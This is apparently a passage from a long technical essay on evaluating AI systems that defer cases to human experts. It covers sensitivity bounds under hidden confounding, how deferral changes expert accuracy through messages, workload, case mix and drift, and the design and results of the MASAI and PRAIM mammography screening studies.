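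so hidden information can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Λ. The doctor in the earlier example treats half of all patients, which is odds of 1. Her private knowledge changes the odds to 4 for Group 1 and ¼ for Group 2, so Λ has to be at least 4.

With Λ = 4, each treated patient can stand for as few as ¼ or as many as 4 untreated patients. The doctor treated 50 of 100 patients, of whom 40 gained 2 and 10 gained nothing. In the worst case, the 10 unsuccessful patients stand for 40 of the untreated and the 40 successful ones stand for the other 10. Treating everyone would then give an average gain of (40 + 10) × 2/100 = 1.0, which is the true value. The best case is 1.75. Gao and Yin print a range that extends to 4, which is impossible when nobody gains more than 2. The worst case exceeds the doctor's average of 1.2 only if Λ is below 3, so an analyst who considered a factor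 of 3 plausible could not conclude that the model should replace the doctor.

*Robust Design and Evaluation* argues that it can be hard to judge a limit on how much missing information affected people's decisions. It shows that the marginal sensitivity model and two similar models each imply limits on outcomes. For example, if Λ is 3, refused applicants can default at no more than three times the rate of similar borrowers. A bank may find that limit easier to discuss than one on the odds of approval.

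### Why differences can be easier to bound

The choice between two decision-makers depends only on the cases where they would decide differently. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to obtain tighter bounds. Suppose the lender is considering a new rule for its 1,000 applicants. A decision is right if it grants a loan that would be repaid or refuses one that would not.

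| | Applicants | Would default | Officers right | New rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 650 | 50 | 600 | 600 |
| Only the officers grant | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Only the new rule grants | 50 | unknown | 0 to 50 | 50 to 0 |
| Both refuse | 250 | unknown | 0 to 250 | same as officers |

The officers' accuracy is between 63 and 93 percent, and the new rule's is between 62 and 92 percent. Both refuse 250 of the same applicants, so they are right about the same ones in that group, whatever those applicants would have done. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this overlap and suggests that the new rule could be anything from 31 points worse to 29 points better. Those extremes are impossible because they assume that all 250 would default when we score one party and repay when we score the other.

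| Assumption about refused applicants | Separate bounds, subtracted | Difference bounded directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | −31 to +29 points | −6 to +4 points |
| In each group, 10 to 30% would default | −4 to +8 points | +1 to +3 points |

Under the assumption, the direct calculation shows that the new rule is better, but the separate bounds do not settle the comparison. The direct calculation's conclusion reverses if 40 percent of the 50 applicants accepted only under the new rule would default, four times the default rate among borrowers.

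Guerdan and colleagues prove that, for accuracy, the direct interval is narrower by at least twice the uncertainty about the cases both refuse. Without the assumption, that is 2 × 25 = 50 points here. The direct interval is no narrower for measures that ignore those cases, such as the share of granted loans that borrowers repay. The uncertainty also wouldn't cancel in the Australian comparison, because the two income groups contain different people.

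Guerdan and colleagues also applied the method to about 48,000 records from a care programme for high-risk patients. They compared doctors who saw an algorithm's score with the algorithm alone, measuring the share of patients turned away who did not need the programme. The direct bounds showed the algorithm alone doing worse in every group except white patients under 65. The subtracted bounds showed this only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers do not draw conclusions about the programme from this result, because the data were a synthetic copy of the original records and the bounds depended on an assumed limit.

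The same cancellation helps when comparing a deferring system with the expert alone. If the expert decides the deferred cases as before, those cases don't affect the difference between the two, even when the expert uses information missing from the data. The only uncertainty comes from cases that the model keeps and would decide differently from the expert.

### Deferring when the bounds overlap

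Researchers have also used bounds to decide which cases to defer. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposes calculating bounds on each patient's treatment effect and deferring if the bounds include zero. *B-Learner* (2023) uses the same rule but estimates the bounds differently.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, make deferral a matter of degree. They estimate the tightest bounds on the average outcome with and without treatment, given the patient's record and a chosen Λ. The two intervals then supply targets for training a model:

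- The target for deferral is the length of the overlap between the intervals divided by the length they cover together.
- The target for each treatment depends on the distance between the midpoints, divided by the same total length so that wide intervals produce less confident choices.

In Li and colleagues' example, the average outcome is between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. The intervals overlap by 7 and together cover 13, so the target for deferral is 7/13 ≈ 0.54. The midpoints are 3 apart, which gives a target of 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 3/13)) ≈ 0.61 for treating and 0.39 for not treating. The trained system takes the option with the highest value, so if it learned these targets exactly, it would treat this patient without deferring, even though they present the example as one of significant overlap. The 2021 rule would defer, because the effect could be anywhere from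 −7 to +13.

Both rules have a more basic weakness, which is that they can fail to defer to a doctor who would do better. In the example of the doctor's two groups of patients, with Λ = 4, the average benefit is between 1.0 and 1.75 if everyone is treated and between 0.5 and 0.875 if nobody is. The intervals don't overlap, so both rules would treat everyone and never consult the doctor, even though she does better than treating everyone or treating nobody. The bounds correctly identify the better treatment for the average patient with this record, but they don't show whether the doctor can tell which patients are exceptions, and that ability is the main reason to defer to her.

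The system can also defer when it shouldn't. If the intervals coincide, Li and colleagues' target for deferral is 1, even if the expert chooses badly or the difference between treatments is trivial. They deliberately leave each patient's observed outcome out of the target, and they criticise a 2024 method by Ghoummaid and Shalit for relying on such noisy data. But those outcomes are the only evidence the records contain of how well the expert does, and averaging over many patients reduces the noise. Li and colleagues' main theorem doesn't remove the problem, because it compares the trained system with a policy defined by the same target.

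### Comparing the expert with the model's worst case

Gao and Yin's method does take the expert's results into account. For deferred cases, it uses the recorded outcomes of the expert's decisions and adds the cost of consulting the expert. For cases the model handles itself, it weights past outcomes to estimate what the model's choices would achieve, and it lets every weight vary as far as the sensitivity model permits. Training alternates between finding the weights that give the worst estimate for the system and adjusting the model and deferral rule to improve that estimate. In the doctor's example with Λ = 4, the method compares her recorded 1.2 with the model's worst case of 1.0 and defers.

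This caution favours existing practice. The model's true average could have been as high as 1.75 and the method would still have chosen the doctor, so a deferral doesn't establish that the expert is better. The choice of objective also matters. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for both the worst-case outcome and the worst-case improvement over an existing policy. Gao and Yin use improvement over a baseline, such as never treating. If the worst-case improvement is positive, the system should beat the baseline, provided the sample is large enough and the assumed limit is not too low.

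They also let the limit vary between experts, so the system can send a case to the person most likely to have useful information. This method and the other deferral methods assume that experts will make the same decisions on deferred cases as they did in the past.

### Can simulated experts validate these methods?

Ordinary records contain only the outcome of the treatment that was given, so researchers test these methods on semi-synthetic data, which combine real features with simulated outcomes or decisions.

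| Study and data | What was real | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Yin, home-equity loans | Applicants' features and repayment records | Three loan officers and the lender's gains and losses |
| Gao and Yin, stroke trial | Patients' features, with outcomes used to fit the simulation | Three doctors and the outcomes under each treatment |
| Gao and Yin, scientific sentences | Labels from five human annotators | The costs of errors and the confounding |
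| Li and colleagues, IHDP (a child-development study) | Features of children and families | The outcomes under each treatment |

In Gao and Yin's loan and stroke tests, the version that chose between individual experts did best when the researchers gave it the correct limits. Setting the limits too high reduced the benefit, but the method still did better than never treating. In a fully synthetic test, a cautious algorithm working alone did worse than the simulated humans, and the deferring system beat both when its limit was close to the true one.

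Li and colleagues repeated the synthetic test ten times and report that their method beat nearly all the other learned policies, even when the assumed Λ was wrong. They found the same on average over 200 versions of the IHDP data, where their system deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's. That it succeeded while deferring so rarely suggests that the model usually chose well without the expert, so we may learn little from this test about the value of private knowledge.

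The simulated experts are also unusually well informed. In Gao and Yin's synthetic test, the hidden variable is whether treatment is better for the patient, and the expert's odds of choosing the better option are Γ times what the record alone would suggest. The true Γ is about 12, so an expert who would otherwise treat half the patients makes the better choice 92 percent of the time. The simulated loan officers and doctors follow the same procedure with lower values of Γ. In these tests, hidden information therefore always improves the expert's decisions. Real experts may also act on prejudice, fatigue or irrelevant details, which can produce the same odds ratio but make their decisions worse.

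The sentence-labelling test avoids some of this by using real human answers. But the researchers created the confounding by deleting the best fifth of outcomes from one group and the worst fifth from the other, so it didn't come from anything the annotators knew. In the IHDP data, the confounding comes from hiding one recorded feature from the model.

Semi-synthetic tests can help find programming errors, check whether a method works when its assumptions hold, and show how quickly it fails when the limit is wrong. They can't establish how much real experts know beyond the record, or whether those experts use that knowledge well. Random audits can establish this when an extra reading doesn't change the outcome. For treatments, a hospital would need to randomise whether the doctor or the model decides, starting with patients for whom the bounds leave it unclear which would decide better.

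## How deferring changes the expert

All the estimates so far treat the radiologist's reading of an X-ray as a fixed property of that image. They assume that she would give the same answer however many other images she read that day, and whatever the system told her about this one. Palomba and colleagues state this in a footnote as the stable unit treatment value assumption, a term they take from Rubin, and leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work. Statisticians usually divide the assumption into two requirements:

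- **No interference:** the result for one case does not depend on who decides the others.
- **Consistency:** "the expert decides" is a single treatment, so the result does not depend on how the case reaches the expert or what comes with it.

A deferring system can break these requirements through the message it shows with a case, the amount of work it sends the expert, the mix of cases, and changes in the expert's skill. Each X-ray then has more than two potential outcomes. The result for image *i* becomes *Tᵢ*(*g*₁, …, *g*₁₀₀₀), which depends on who decides each of the 1,000 images, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments.

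The model's answer to an image doesn't depend on the radiologist's workload. If the hospital logs those answers, the 15-point effect and the 3-point system gain are still correct for the present arrangement compared with deferring nothing. But the hospital can't assume that the radiologist would still be right 75 percent of the time if the threshold, message or shift length changed. It also can't treat the 15 points as the average of 200 separate effects, because withholding one image from her might change how she reads the other 199.

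### The message shown with a case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people classify an image differently when they know that a model deferred it. They recruited 198 people online and asked each of them to decide whether there was an animal in each of 80 camera-trap photographs, all of which a model had deferred. Every participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions, allocated at random. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

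| Participants' accuracy | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "Model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from averages in the paper. Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy, and showing them its prediction lowered it. Both differences were statistically significant. Since the model was right half the time, the effect on the deferred is 8.4 points with no message and 11.9 points when people know only that the model deferred. The people, photographs and model are the same in both conditions, so "the expert decides" is a different treatment depending on what the expert is told.

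The prediction did harm because people followed it more when it was wrong. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the model's correct predictions, which left less room for improvement. If these effects held, showing the prediction would help only if the model were right on more than 63 percent of deferred cases (8.7/13.8). In the full test set, it was right on 57.7 percent of deferred cases.

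Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder on photographs they knew to be difficult, but they didn't measure how long people took. The design may also exaggerate the benefit, because participants saw the deferral message on only half of the photographs and may have relaxed on the rest. In a working system, people would see only deferred photographs. The researchers doubt that the specific results would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better with the deferral message, but two people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

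Telling experts that an AI has abstained can also change the kind of error they make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who decided every case themselves, with an AI that showed some of its predictions and withheld others. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate ones did to treatment accuracy. But clinicians made significantly more false negatives when they learned that the AI had abstained. A hospital that tracked only accuracy could overlook this increase in missed disease.

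*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment. The plan for its second round was to have 2,000 participants assess eight claims under each of several information conditions. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people with the AI's prediction shown, but showing the prediction added a negligible benefit over automating the confident cases alone. Both this experiment and the camera-trap experiment suggest that a low-confidence prediction is of little use to the person who receives the case, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

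Montreuil and colleagues' method for expert-conditional advice lets the system choose both which expert to ask and what to tell that expert. Suppose one expert errs on 10 percent of one kind of case and another on 20 percent, but the second errs on only 5 percent after reading a relevant document. If the document costs less than 5 percent of the loss from an error, the system should choose the second expert and supply the document. The method treats experts as fixed functions, and training with full data involves trying every source of advice with every expert, which is much easier with programs than with people.

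### Workload and queues

Suppose the hospital considers deferring 300 X-rays per 1,000 instead of 200, and that the radiologist would read the additional 100 images slightly better than the model does. The extra work would also make her less accurate on the 200 she already reads. (These figures replace the earlier ones for images just below the threshold.)

| | Defer 200 | Defer 300 |
|---|---|---|
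| First 200 images | Expert right on 150 (75%) | Expert right on 144 (72%) |
| Next 100 images | Model right on 80 | Expert right on 85 |
| Other 700 images | Model right on 680 | Model right on 680 |
| System accuracy | 91.0% | 90.9% |

The wider rule gains five correct readings on the added images and loses six on the others. An evaluator who compared the radiologist with the model on the added images would find a positive effect of 5 points. The effect on all 300 deferred images would also be positive, at (229 − 200)/300 = 9.7 points. Yet the hospital would pay for 100 more readings and get one fewer right. In general,

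change in system accuracy = (share of cases added × effect on them) + (share already deferred × change in expert accuracy on them).

In this example, the wider deferral rule changes overall accuracy by 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.1 points. The first term is the gain on the newly deferred images, and the second is the loss on the first 200 images from the expert's extra load. The effect at the threshold leaves out the second term, even if the continuity assumption holds. The wider rule increases overall accuracy only if the extra load lowers the expert's accuracy on the first 200 images by less than 2.5 points. A loss of that size is easy to miss, because a comparison of 200 images read before the change with 200 read after it has a margin of error of about 9 points.

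There is evidence that radiologists perform worse as the working day goes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from the number of cases read, which is what a deferral rule controls.

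Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, study that question with simulated experts. If ρ is the number of cases the expert has already decided in a session, accuracy first rises from a starting level to a peak as the expert warms up. It then declines according to

*w*(ρ) = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + exp[*k*(ρ − *m*)]),

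where *w*_base is the level that a very tired expert approaches, *m* is the workload at the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's sets of values and a session of 200 cases, the expert starts at 90 percent and is almost always right after ten cases. Accuracy then falls to 85 percent after 75 cases and 72 percent after 100. Only deferred cases add to the workload, and the expert recovers fully between sessions but not during them.

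The best rule under these conditions has to consider the expert's current workload as well as the case, because deferring a case now makes the expert less reliable later. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a rule that considers both while keeping the number of deferrals within set limits. They report that it outperforms existing methods at every coverage they tested and also works with fatigue curves that were not used in training. This shows that ignoring fatigue worsens performance when fatigue follows curves of this kind. But the simulated expert's chance of being right depends only on workload, so a tired expert is as likely to misread an obvious shadow as a faint one. The experiments can't show how quickly real radiologists tire or which images they begin to misread.

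Deferring more cases can do harm even if the expert never makes a mistake. In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) assume that experts are always right but have limited time, so deferred cases wait in a queue. Suppose that waiting costs $1 per case per period, and that the expert has an even chance of finishing one case in each period. A formula in the paper then gives the average cost of clearing a queue of *b* cases as *b*(*b* + 1) dollars if no more arrive. Adding a case costs $2 if the queue is empty, but $10 ($30 − $20) if four cases are waiting. If an error costs $50 and the model has a 90 percent chance of being right, the expected loss from keeping the case is $5. The system should therefore defer the case if the queue is empty and keep it if four are waiting.

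Saketos and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on mathematical and medical questions answered by language models, with no human experts. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the simulated experts could clear it every round, but it was essential for good results when they could not. If a hospital's outcome is "a correct reading within the hour", interference begins once images queue, because deferring one image can delay the reading of another.

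### A different mix of cases

Deferral rules also change the mix of cases the expert sees. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined three rules on chest X-rays, using a training set in which only 3 percent of images showed pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred about a tenth of all images, they deferred 38 to 48 percent of those with pneumothorax. If 3 percent of incoming patients had the condition, it would appear in roughly 12 to 15 percent of the images the radiologist received.

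Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of images affects people's answers. They recruited 300 people online and analysed data from the 226 who stayed on the study page. Each participant classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, knowing that a model had deferred them. The images came from the same two pools for everyone, and only the proportion from each pool varied.

| Participants' accuracy | 90% smooth | Half and half | 90% non-smooth |
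|---|---|---|---|
| On smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| On non-smooth galaxies | 86% | about 78% | about 65% |
| On all galaxies shown | 65% | 75% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others.) People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy they saw most. The researchers' test for an overall difference between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.74), despite the differences in the bottom row, because it gives both kinds of galaxy equal weight, so gains on the rare kind offset losses on the common kind. But system accuracy depends on the galaxies people actually receive. If participants with the 90 percent smooth mix had been as accurate on each kind as those with the balanced mix, they would have scored about 73 percent overall, so the change in their behaviour lowered their accuracy by about 8 points. For the 90 percent non-smooth mix, the reduction was about 11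 points.

Research on visual search would have predicted the opposite pattern, because airport screeners and readers of mammograms tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their result reflects a "test-taker's effect", in which people doubt a long run of identical answers because they expect a more even mix. The figures in the table fit this explanation. People who saw 90 percent smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only about 57 percent of the time, and those who saw 10 percent did so about 39 percent of the time. With the uneven mixes, people who changed their answer after a long run were also more likely to be wrong. The researchers call this evidence exploratory.

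The experiment shows that the mix of deferred cases can change people's answers to the same images. It is weaker evidence about radiologists, because participants had little training and no feedback, and the 90 percent mixes resemble what two of the three rules deferred after the researchers had made one kind of galaxy very scarce in the training data. In the X-ray example, deferral makes the mix more even, which might help a radiologist who would otherwise see pneumothorax in 3 percent of images. A hospital would have to measure the effect for itself. Telling experts how common each finding is among deferred cases might reduce the problem.

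*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports more favourable results for delegation. The 196 participants performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability to do the task. But as Pesenti and colleagues describe the experiment, it compared images the AI had deferred with images drawn at random. If the AI tended to defer images that people find easy, participants would score higher on them even if delegation did not change any of their answers. The better performance is therefore weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than either of the experiments that varied the message or the mix while keeping the pool of images the same.

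### Changes in skill over time

Over weeks or months, a radiologist who reads only deferred images might get better at difficult ones, or lose practice in recognising healthy lungs. Her accuracy can also vary for reasons unrelated to the system, such as the time of day.

If practice on earlier deferred cases changes the expert's later answers, then deferring one case can affect the outcome of another, which is called interference. If the expert's accuracy depends only on the time of day, each image still has one expert answer at a given moment, but the effect of deferring it varies over the day. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80 percent of deferred images in the morning and 70 percent in the afternoon, and the model is right on 60 percent of them at any hour. Deferring these images then raises accuracy by 20 percentage points in the morning and 10 in the afternoon. An image on which the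 model has a 75 percent chance of being right may be worth deferring in the morning but not in the afternoon.

Mou and colleagues train deferral rules for experts whose accuracy drifts in this way. Their rule receives the expert's most recent verified result with each new case, and they report that it consistently beats a standard rule that ignores time. The experts are simulated in all three tasks, but for everyday photographs the accuracy curves come from real annotators in the CIFAR-10H data. Nine of those annotators became more than 10 points less accurate between the first and second halves of their sessions. They stand out for the size of their decline, so they show that large declines occur, but not how common they are.

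The simulated experts' accuracy depends on a case's position in the sequence, not on how many cases the system has sent them, so the tests cover drift but not fatigue caused by deferral. In a hospital, the rule would receive the radiologist's results only for images it defers. If it stopped deferring to her after a run of errors, it would get no new evidence that she had recovered unless she were occasionally given an extra image to read.

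### Why stored labels can't show these effects

Most learning-to-defer benchmarks don't involve an expert at test time. Annotators labelled every case in advance, and when the rule "defers" a case, a program looks up one of their labels. Lowering coverage from 90 to 10 percent means nine times as many lookups, but it can't tire the annotators. A message sent with a deferred case can't affect their answers either, because they gave them years earlier.

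The data cover only one arrangement, in which people labelled every case and no model deferred to them. Researchers can use the data to study which cases people find hard, but not what people would answer under a deferral rule, because the benchmark relies on the assumption that their answers would stay the same. Bondi and colleagues criticise earlier studies for this, including one that collected new labels from online workers without telling them about the model's prediction or its decision to defer.

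This limitation applies to Palomba and colleagues' estimates from real datasets, such as effects of about 7 points for everyday photographs and 9 for hate speech at 50 percent coverage. Telling people about the deferral changed accuracy by 3.5 points in the camera-trap experiment, and an uneven mix lowered it by 8 to 11 points in the galaxy experiment. Those experiments used different tasks, so their figures can't be used to correct the benchmark estimates, but changes of this size could halve such an estimate or cancel it.

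Stored labels can also help define the truth they are scored against. In Galaxy Zoo, the "expert" is one of the 30 annotators whose majority view counts as correct. If 18 of them called a galaxy smooth, a randomly chosen annotator has a 60 percent chance of being "right". That chance can't fall below 50 percent for any galaxy, because the majority's answer counts as correct even when most annotators were misled. The expert accuracy of 74.3 percent therefore measures how much annotators agree with each other. The expert's own vote counts for more in the hate speech data, where the correct label is the majority view of only three annotators.

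Using new participants avoids this overlap, but the camera-trap and galaxy experiments still treated the consensus of earlier volunteers as the truth. For X-rays, a later test that confirms or rules out the disease would be a better standard.

### Making the whole regime the treatment

When the arrangement affects the expert, the evaluator can compare complete arrangements, much as the hospital compared two pipelines, instead of decisions on single cases. A deferral regime *r* specifies everything that might change the answers: the model, the deferral rule, the message, the number of cases per session and the order in which they arrive. If *Tᵢ*(*r*) is the correctness of the final answer to case *i* under regime *r*, the regime's accuracy is

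*A*(*r*) = E[(1/*n*) × Σ *Tᵢ*(*r*)],

and the effect of replacing *r* with *r*′ is *A*(*r*′) − *A*(*r*). In the workload example this is −0.1 points, which correctly includes the six readings lost to fatigue. The effect on the deferred can still describe a single regime, as long as the hospital reports it with that regime's deferral rate, message and workload.

This definition allows interference between images on the same day, but the days must not affect one another. If a radiologist is still tired on Tuesday from Monday's longer list, the hospital should assign regimes by the week or by the radiologist. Larger units make the estimates less precise. In a trial that randomises regimes by day, 1,000 X-rays read on one day provide much less information than 1,000 independent observations.

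The number of possible regimes is another difficulty, since three thresholds, four messages and two shift lengths already make 24. An evaluator can reduce this number by assuming that other cases affect the expert only through a summary, such as how many the expert has already read. Zhang and colleagues base their simulation on this assumption, which replaces 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of assignments with at most 1,000 levels of workload. The assumption would be wrong if five difficult images tire a radiologist more than ten easy ones.

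Researchers may also be able to predict how some regimes would perform without trying them. Agarwal and colleagues measured how people responded to AI predictions, used the results to forecast the performance of policies not included in the estimation, and report that the forecasts were accurate. Their method allows for biased beliefs and reduced effort without a detailed theory of how people decide. A hospital that used it to choose a message would still have to measure how its radiologists respond to a longer list of images.

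## Testing the whole pipeline in use

A hospital has to give its radiologists a longer list of images to find out how they respond to it. This requires studying the whole pipeline in ordinary use: the model, the deferral rule, the experts and whatever follows from their decisions. Such a study differs from a classifier test in almost every part of its design.

| | Test of a classifier | Study of a pipeline |
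|---|---|---|
| Unit | One labelled case | A case, an expert or a whole site |
| Comparison | Another classifier on the same cases | The previous arrangement, or another complete one |
| Outcome | Agreement with the label | What happens to people after the final decision |
| Costs | Computing time | Experts' hours, follow-up tests, delays and software |
| Duration | The time it takes to run the model | Long enough for outcomes to appear and experts to adapt |

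How long a test takes depends largely on the outcome it measures. In breast screening, a hospital knows within months how many cancers a new arrangement detects. But early detection is valuable mainly if it leads to fewer interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next screening. Counting these takes about two years, and by then the vendor may have updated the model several times.

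### Randomising cases, experts or sites

For a given number of patients, randomising individual cases gives the most precise result. It works well if how one case is handled doesn't affect the others and radiologists can switch between arrangements without carrying habits over. If radiologists learn from the model, they will apply what they learn to the control cases, so it is better to randomise radiologists and have each work under one arrangement. If they share a queue or discuss each other's cases, the hospital group should randomise whole sites.

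Larger units reduce precision because images read by the same radiologist share her strengths and weaknesses. If there are *n* cases in total, *m* from each radiologist, and the correlation between results from the same radiologist is ρ, the trial is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. Suppose 20 radiologists read 100 images each and ρ is 0.02. The 2,000 images are then worth about 670. If each radiologist read 1,000 images instead, the 20,000 images would still be worth only about 950, so recruiting more radiologists helps much more than adding images.

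An organisation that plans to switch every site anyway can switch them in stages, in random order. Suppose hospital X adopts a deferring system in March and hospital Y in June. Between February and April, accuracy rises by 5 points at X and by 1 point at Y, which still uses the old arrangement. If accuracy at X would also have risen by 1 point without the new system, the system's effect is 4 points. This assumption is risky with only two hospitals, but with many sites the random order makes it true on average.

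Later switches are harder to evaluate. Suppose accuracy at Y rises by 5 points after it switches in June, while X gains 2 more points, one of them because its radiologists are still learning to use the system. Subtracting X's gain from Y's gives 3 points, which understates the effect. Analysts should therefore compare each new adopter only with sites that have not yet switched. Once every site has switched, no such comparison is possible, so a staggered rollout can't identify effects that take longer to develop than the rollout, such as a gradual loss of skill.

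### The MASAI trial in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

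In the AI arm, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored below 10, and two read the 7 percent that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also display marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. They were told to recall women for further tests if their risk was in roughly the top 1 percent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

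In MASAI, the AI determined how many radiologists read each woman's mammogram, but at least one always did. The trial therefore tested triage, not full deferral, and it can't show what would happen if a model cleared women by itself.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the two-year results, which fill the last three rows below.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
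|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI arm detected 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 51 percent) and did 44 percent fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out a rise of more than 20 percent, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

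The sensitivity reported for the control arm is probably too high. Sensitivity was calculated as the cancers detected at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 in the AI arm and 262 of 355 in the control arm. Random assignment should give the arms about the same number of women with cancer, and chance would produce a gap as large as 65 only about 2 percent of the time. The control arm therefore probably contained more cancers that both radiologists missed and that caused no symptoms within two years. If it had 420 in all, its sensitivity was 62 percent rather than 74 percent. Some of the missed cancers would have become dangerous later and others might never have harmed anyone, but two years of follow-up can't distinguish them.

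The saving in work is also hard to convert into money. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (2026), a Norwegian study, gives the time per reading as 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in MASAI would take about 400 to 800 hours. The Norwegian researchers concluded that even halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate impact on radiologists' overall workload, because they spend much of their time on other tasks.

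The same 16 radiologists read for both arms of the trial. They rolled a die before each session to decide which arm to read, and they knew which arm it was. Anything they learned from the AI's marks could have improved their control readings, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller. The trial had also already cut total readings in their departments by about 22 percent, so the control arm may not represent a department without AI.

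An earlier analysis had found a smaller gain, so Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have improved as they got used to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the rates for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, so the rates among the remaining 26,000 or so must have been about 7 and 4.5. This fits a learning curve, but chance could easily produce a change of that size in the ratio.

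The AI failed to analyse 342 examinations in its arm. These had standard reading instead, but the researchers still counted them in the AI arm. This suits a pipeline study because a hospital that buys the software has to deal with such failures, although a test of the classifier would normally leave those images out.

### PRAIM and the choice of software

The PRAIM study in Germany was much larger than MASAI but did not randomise anyone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women in an AI group with 201,079 in a control group. At least one of the two radiologists used an AI-supported viewer in the AI group, while both used other software in the control group. The AI tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal. It also showed an alert if a radiologist cleared an examination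 that it had rated highly suspicious.

Radiologists chose their software separately for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, the control group had a higher proportion of women likely to have cancer. The researchers learned of this while collecting data and had to change their analysis plan.

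The published counts are enough to show how large the bias was.

| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.1 (20 of 154,891) | 0.2 (25 of 107,164) |
| Not tagged normal | 15.7 (1,659 of 105,848) | 12.5 (1,177 of 93,915) |
| All women, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| All women, if both groups had the same share of tags | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The recorded rates differ by 8 percent. Giving both groups the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations raises the difference to 23 percent. Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for which radiologists read each examination, since some are more skilled and some used the AI more often. They estimated *e*, the chance that an examination would be in the AI group given its tag and its radiologists. They then gave each AI-group examination a weight of 1 − *e* and each control examination a weight of *e*. This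 method, called overlap weighting, gives the most influence to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

After weighting, the detection rates were 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000, an increase of 17.6 percent with an interval of 5.7 to 30.8 percent. The weighting more than doubled the recorded difference in detection. It also reversed the difference in recalls, which were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000 before weighting and 37.4 and 38.3 after. Because the adjustment changed the results this much, they depend heavily on whether it is right.

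Weighting can balance only the factors the researchers included. The untagged examinations range from slightly unusual to very suspicious, and the tag doesn't distinguish between them. Before weighting, the AI rated 3.7 percent of the untagged examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, compared with 3.3 percent in the control group. Adjusting for the radiologists may remove this difference, but any that remained would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Radiologists may also have switched software for unrecorded reasons, such as something they noticed when they opened the image.

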